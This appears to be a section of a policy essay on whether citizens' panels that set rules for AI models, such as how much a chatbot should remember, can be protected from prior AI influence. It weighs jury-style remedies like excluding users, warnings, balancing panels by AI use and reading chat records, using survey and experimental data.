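The American figures for age and income come from Gottfried and colleagues, and those for education come from NORC. The European figures come from Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), which counts people who had used generative AI in the three months before a 2025 survey. The pollsters asked different questions, so readers can compare percentages within a row but not between surveys.

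In a pool with equal numbers of Americans from Pew's four age groups (18 to 29, 30 to 49, 50 to 64, and 65 and over), excluding everyone who uses a chatbot would raise the oldest group's share from 25% to 37% and cut the youngest group's to 16%. In some countries, few young people would be left. businessforum.ro's *Eurostat* (2026) reports that 83.5% of young people in Greece and 82.8% in Estonia use AI. Excluding only daily users would remove fewer people, but it would still remove a third of Americans aged 30 to 49, compared with 7% of those aged 65 and over. Exclusion would have little effect on the balance between Republicans and Democrats, who are about equally likely to use chatbots.

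Organisers could correct the age balance by inviting more young people who don't use AI. But a 22-year-old who avoids chatbots in 2026 is unusual and may not think like other 22-year-olds. According to Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten non-users give lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. A panel of non-users would probably start out more worried than the public about privacy, the issue this panel has to decide.

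Exclusion would also change the panel's views on AI, much as removing opponents of the death penalty changes a jury. In NORC's survey of 1,090 adults in November 2025, 66% of daily users expected AI to make society better over the next 20 years, compared with 19% of people who never used it. Removing daily users would lower the share among all adults from 37% to about 29%, while removing people who had never used AI would raise it to about 47%.

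NORC suggests that familiarity with AI builds confidence in it. If so, excluding daily users would remove some of AI's influence. But people who already like AI probably use it more, and to that extent excluding them would only remove one side of the argument. Comparing users with non-users in a survey doesn't show how much of the difference in confidence comes from using AI and how much from already liking it.

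Organisers could easily borrow one kind of juror challenge from the courts. They could exclude the developer's employees and shareholders, just as the law kept a party's relatives off the jury. They would only need to establish a person's connection to the company, not how the person formed their values.

A worked example shows how much a questionnaire could achieve for everyone else. Suppose AI has influenced 700 of the 1,000 people in a pool in a way the organisers consider improper. The questionnaire flags 60% of these people and 30% of the rest, and the organisers remove everyone it flags.

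| | Influenced | Not influenced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Flagged and removed | 420 | 90 | 510 |
| Remaining | 280 | 210 | 490 |

The organisers would have dismissed more than half of the pool, and 57% of those left would still be influenced. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, say citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members. An assembly of 100 drawn from the remaining 490 people would have an average of 57 influenced members, compared with 70 without screening.

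The result is poor mainly because AI had influenced so many people to begin with. If it had influenced only 100 of the 1,000, the same questionnaire would leave 670 people, of whom 40, or 6%, had been influenced. A court usually hopes for a pool like this, in which most people have no strong opinion about the defendant.

In the original example, a far better questionnaire, which caught 90% of the influenced and wrongly flagged only 10% of the others, would remove 660 people, and 21% of those remaining would still be influenced. Organisers would also struggle to measure the questionnaire's error rates, because they would need to know who had really been influenced. If they had another way to find that out, they would not need the questionnaire.

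### Moving the panel or waiting

A change of venue would mean recruiting where few people use AI. This would lower average exposure, but it would not identify the people whose values formed with AI. Within the EU, the organisers could recruit in Romania instead of Denmark. They could also recruit in the Global South, where Microsoft estimates that 15.4% of working-age people used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 27.5% in the Global North.

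People in countries with low AI use differ from heavy users in far more than their use of AI. By contrast, when the Oklahoma City bombing trial moved to Denver, the new jurors resembled the old ones in most ways except that fewer of them knew a victim. Microsoft reports that 65.7% of people in the Global South have internet access and 48.2% have basic digital skills, compared with 90.1% and 70.1% in the North. If a panel from low-use countries reached a different conclusion about privacy, the organisers could not tell whether the cause was less AI use or a different religion, income or experience of government. Danes might also reasonably object to a panel of Romanians setting the rules for a tool that Danes use much more.

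A better reason to invite people from countries where AI use is low is that they may notice assumptions that Western users take for granted. Enríquez and colleagues warn that language models are systematically biased towards Western cultural values. This supports adding such people to a panel, but not replacing everyone else with them.

Places where AI use is low are also becoming harder to find. The share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center. Microsoft found that the share of people using AI in South Korea grew by 43% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026.

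Organisers could instead ask the chosen members to give up AI for some months before the panel meets. Follow-up studies of AI conversations suggest that one month would remove perhaps a tenth of the influence built up over four years. A year might remove most of it or very little, depending on whether some of it is permanent.

Paying people to avoid AI might be affordable. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, researchers paid participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, or $25 a week. At that rate, keeping 100 panel members off AI for six months would cost about $65,000. But people would probably want more money to give up a tool they need for work, and some might use it anyway, as some participants in the experiment did with social media.

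The people most able to abstain from AI would be those who depend on it least. Eurostat reports that more than half of AI users aged 25 to 64 use it for work, and that 62% of users aged 16 to 24 use it for school or university. A student who has to submit essays alongside classmates using AI could hardly join the panel. Members who did abstain might still read AI search summaries without realising it. Abstaining also would not shield them from colleagues and relatives who repeat what AI has told them.

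### Warning panel members about AI

Warnings are the cheapest remedy and the one researchers have tested most directly, but the results conflict. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before an AI model argued against their view on a political topic, some participants read that such models can sound confident, may have motives beyond giving accurate information, and may present only one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

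In the groups without a warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that movement may have been regression to the mean, which a warning could not prevent, so the warning may have blocked more than half of the actual persuasion. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would take, but this added no detectable protection.

*Just the Facts*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, found a different result for conspiracy theories. The researchers told 132 participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. These participants' belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 points among 333 people who had not been told. The difference could easily be due to chance.

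The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the conspiracy experiment could reliably detect only a large loss of persuasion, about 53% to 63%. Its estimates make it unlikely that the announcement halved the effect, but the experiment could have missed a reduction of a quarter or a third.

The two messages also differed in content. The warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, that the AI might leave things out, gave people a reason to doubt the information. The conspiracy participants learned only that the AI was trying to persuade them. That is a weak reason to reject a checkable fact, such as how a building collapsed, and facts seem to account for most of the persuasion in those conversations. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Omissions matter more on political questions, which usually have reasonable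 arguments on both sides. Orchinik and Rand expect that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

How much privacy to give up for better answers is closer to a political question than to a conspiracy theory, so Orchinik and Rand's result is the better guide to how a warning might affect people about to discuss it with AI. But in both studies the warning came first, and panel members would already have had their conversations. A participant who knows that an argument may be one-sided can look for what it leaves out while reading it, whereas Nora would have to remember three years of conversations and work out which of them had left something out.

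A warning on the panel's first morning is more like telling a juror to disregard a newspaper article they read months ago, and such instructions often fail. The warning might also make people discount views they have good reason to hold. If Nora changed her mind because she had checked the medical research, a general warning about AI would give her a reason to doubt a conclusion that doesn't depend on the assistant.

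Even an early warning may not protect people from less obvious persuasion. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even though the researchers had warned them about the bias beforehand. People may argue with a chatbot they distrust but accept a suggested phrase without seeing it as an argument.

The experiments support warning ordinary users more than they support warning panel members. If chatbots displayed such a warning now, people invited to a panel in 2028 would have seen it during their conversations for two years. But Orchinik and Rand's participants saw the warning once, shortly before a single conversation, and people might soon ignore a notice they see every day.

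### Comparing users instead of removing them

Organisers could make sure that a panel includes people who use AI a lot, a little and not at all, and people who use different models, without having to decide which individuals AI has influenced. Adding AI use to the selection criteria would be a small step from current practice, because organisers already try to match a panel to the population. Revel and Pénigaud quote the political scientist James Fishkin, who wants panels to be as representative as possible "in both demographics and attitudes".

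If AI has influenced 70% of the public, it will have influenced about 70% of a representative panel too, so a balanced panel would not reduce the share of influenced people. Its advantage is that it would include every group, so heavy users would have to defend their views to people who never use AI, and vice versa.

Balancing a panel by the brands of AI its members use would guard against the influence of a single company. In Pew's survey, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 6% Claude, and some people used several. A random panel of 100 would include about 44 ChatGPT users and six Claude users. Organisers could recruit more users of the smaller brands, especially if the company behind the largest one has a stake in the decision. But balancing the brands will not help if all the models lean the same way.

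A panel of 100 people is too small to balance every combination of age, education and AI use. Four age groups, three levels of education and three levels of AI use make 36 combinations, with fewer than three people in each on average. Organisers would have to match the population on each trait separately and accept that some combinations, such as older people with little education who use AI daily, might be absent.

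If a panel includes both light and heavy AI users, the organisers can also compare them. Before the members meet, the organisers could ask each one privately how long an AI model should remember what users say. Suppose 65% of heavy users want it to remember everything, but only 40% of light users do. The organisers would then have reason to suspect that AI use might affect the outcome. They could check whether the gap persisted among people of the same age and education, and whether it narrowed after the two groups heard each other's reasons.

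With 50 people in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting only a gap of about 28 percentage points or more, so they could easily miss the one in this example. Detecting a 10-point gap would take nearly 400 people in each group. It would make sense to ask the question in a large public survey first, then use the panel to explore the reasons for the answers.

If light and heavy users agreed, the organisers could worry less about how much people used AI. But AI could still have influenced everybody, for instance because light users read articles that others wrote with it. If the two groups disagreed, AI would not necessarily be the cause, since heavy users are younger and better educated and may have held different views before they used a chatbot.

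Surveys from before ChatGPT's release could help with both problems, because they show what people thought before chatbots became popular. Surveys that question the same people repeatedly would be best. Suppose the share who were very worried about privacy fell from 70% to 60% among people who later became heavy chatbot users, and from 70% to 66% among the rest. Something that affected everyone may explain the four-point drop common to both groups. The extra six points among heavy users might be due to AI, or to something else they have in common, such as office jobs.

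Suitable records are scarce. Eurostat first asked about AI in its survey in 2025, and Pew Research Center's figures on ChatGPT use start in 2023. Researchers would therefore have to contact people from older surveys again and ask when they began using AI. Hardly anyone had been asked by 2019 whether a chatbot should remember its users, so to learn what the public thought then, researchers would have to rely on older questions about privacy in general.

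Public writing could fill some gaps. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes research by Sarkar and colleagues that traced changes in political attitudes on forums such as Reddit without any influence from language models. Knowing how much opinions change without AI is useful before blaming AI for a change. But people who post on Reddit are not typical citizens, and old posts rarely address the exact question a panel has to decide.

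An old survey can show that values have changed, but not that the old ones were better. In 2021 many people may have had no clear view on what a machine should remember, because the question had never affected them. Organisers could show the panel how opinion had shifted and let members discuss the reasons, without treating the earlier answers as correct.

### Reading people's chat records

Chat records would show what a person had asked an AI and what it had replied, and some people have agreed to share theirs with researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under EU data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT data and then donated their conversations, after the researchers had explained the risks. With Nora's records, organisers could check whether her assistant had ever mentioned data leaks.

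Donated records are often incomplete. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) asked people which other chatbots they used but collected only their ChatGPT histories. A citizen who discussed politics with Grok could donate four years of ChatGPT conversations that contain no politics.

The people who agree to share may also be unusual. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 users who donated their chat histories were more likely than other participants to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves in their chats. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* asked ChatGPT users for a further set of records, covering their work on a research platform, and the 425 who agreed used ChatGPT about as often as the 342 others in the group. But these were established users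 who took part in paid research, so their choices are weak evidence of how a random citizen would respond to such a request.

Many citizens would have good reason to refuse to hand over their chatbot conversations. About a quarter of American adults under 50 use chatbots for medical advice, and the records may also describe friends and relatives who never agreed to share anything. If taking part required it, the people most protective of their privacy would stay away, and the panel would lean towards letting AI remember everything.

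Software could search the records so that nobody has to read them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* did this by running automatic classifiers on users' conversations and linking the results to the same users' survey answers. But this requires access to the logs, and the companies that run the chatbots own much of the data, as *Long-term Measurements* points out. A panel could therefore have to rely on a developer to report whether its product had influenced the people about to make rules for it.

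The records also can't show what Nora thought when she read the replies. She may have ignored a persuasive argument or changed her mind because of a passing remark. Chat records are therefore more useful for studying thousands of volunteers, whose opinions researchers can measure before and after their chats, than for deciding whether one person should sit on a panel.

### How organisers influence the panel

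The people who arrange a panel influence it before it begins by deciding what to ask, which experts will speak and what goes into the briefing papers. Like officials who draft a rule before public comment, they can settle a good deal in advance.

The wording of the question is the clearest case. Asking "Should an AI model remember what users tell it unless they object?" makes remembering the default, while asking "Should an AI model forget what users tell it unless they ask it to remember?" makes forgetting the default. Revel and Pénigaud note that critics of opinion polls have long made this complaint. They add that it also applies to deliberative polling, in which a sample of citizens answers questions before and after a structured discussion, because participants can debate only the options the organisers give them. If nobody lists "do not collect the data at all", the panel may never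 consider it.

Experts matter because panels change people's minds. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that participants learn facts, take account of evidence and often move towards more moderate positions. This is the purpose of a panel, and it isn't contamination if the evidence is balanced. But a briefing on Saturday morning has almost no time to fade before a vote on Sunday afternoon, so it could easily outweigh what is left of a conversation with AI two years earlier.

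Screening would give organisers still more influence. On NORC's figures, the share of panellists who expect AI to improve society could be 29% if organisers excluded daily users as biased, or 47% if they excluded non-users as ignorant, even though both panels came from the same public. Either rule could sound reasonable, but a developer that paid for the panel would have reason to prefer excluding non-users.

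Organisers can test their own influence much more easily than the influence of AI. They can randomly divide 200 citizens into two panels and give them different experts or differently worded questions, but nobody can randomly decide who used a chatbot for the past four years. If the two panels reached different conclusions, the organisers would know that their choices had affected the result. They could also let groups that disagree about AI each choose half of the experts, and publish the question early enough for critics to propose a better one.

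### Where the jury comparison fails

Courts assume that they can find twelve people whom publicity about the case has influenced little or not at all. Experiments on mock jurors also need such people, as a comparison group. For AI, that group still exists but is shrinking. In 2025, two thirds of EU residents aged 16 to 74 had not used generative AI in the previous three months. They were older and less educated than the users, and many of them must have read something that AI helped to write.

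A jury also decides one case, so a court can list what jurors should not know. The judge in Mu'Min's trial needed only 47 newspaper articles to do this. AI gives each user different answers on thousands of subjects, and any of those answers might affect what the user thinks about privacy or honesty, so no organiser could compile a comparable list.

The organisers' job is easier than a court's in one respect, because a developer can put the same question to a second panel next year, or to panels in several countries at once. A court can't keep retrying a defendant to see whether new juries agree. If one panel turned out to be badly chosen, the developer could still change the rule.

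The hardest difference to overcome between a jury and a panel is that nobody can check the panel's answer, whereas new evidence sometimes shows that a jury convicted an innocent person. Steingrüber and Baum argue that people cannot be certain which values are right, or even whether there is a right answer. So even if screening removed every influenced person, organisers could not tell whether it had improved the panel's recommendations.

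The organisers can still check the facts behind a recommendation. Each member could write down what they believe about data leaks, medical research and the cost of private services before voting on what an AI model should remember. If most of those who voted for a long memory thought leaks almost never happened, and the companies' records showed otherwise, the organisers could give the panel the correct figures and ask it to vote again.
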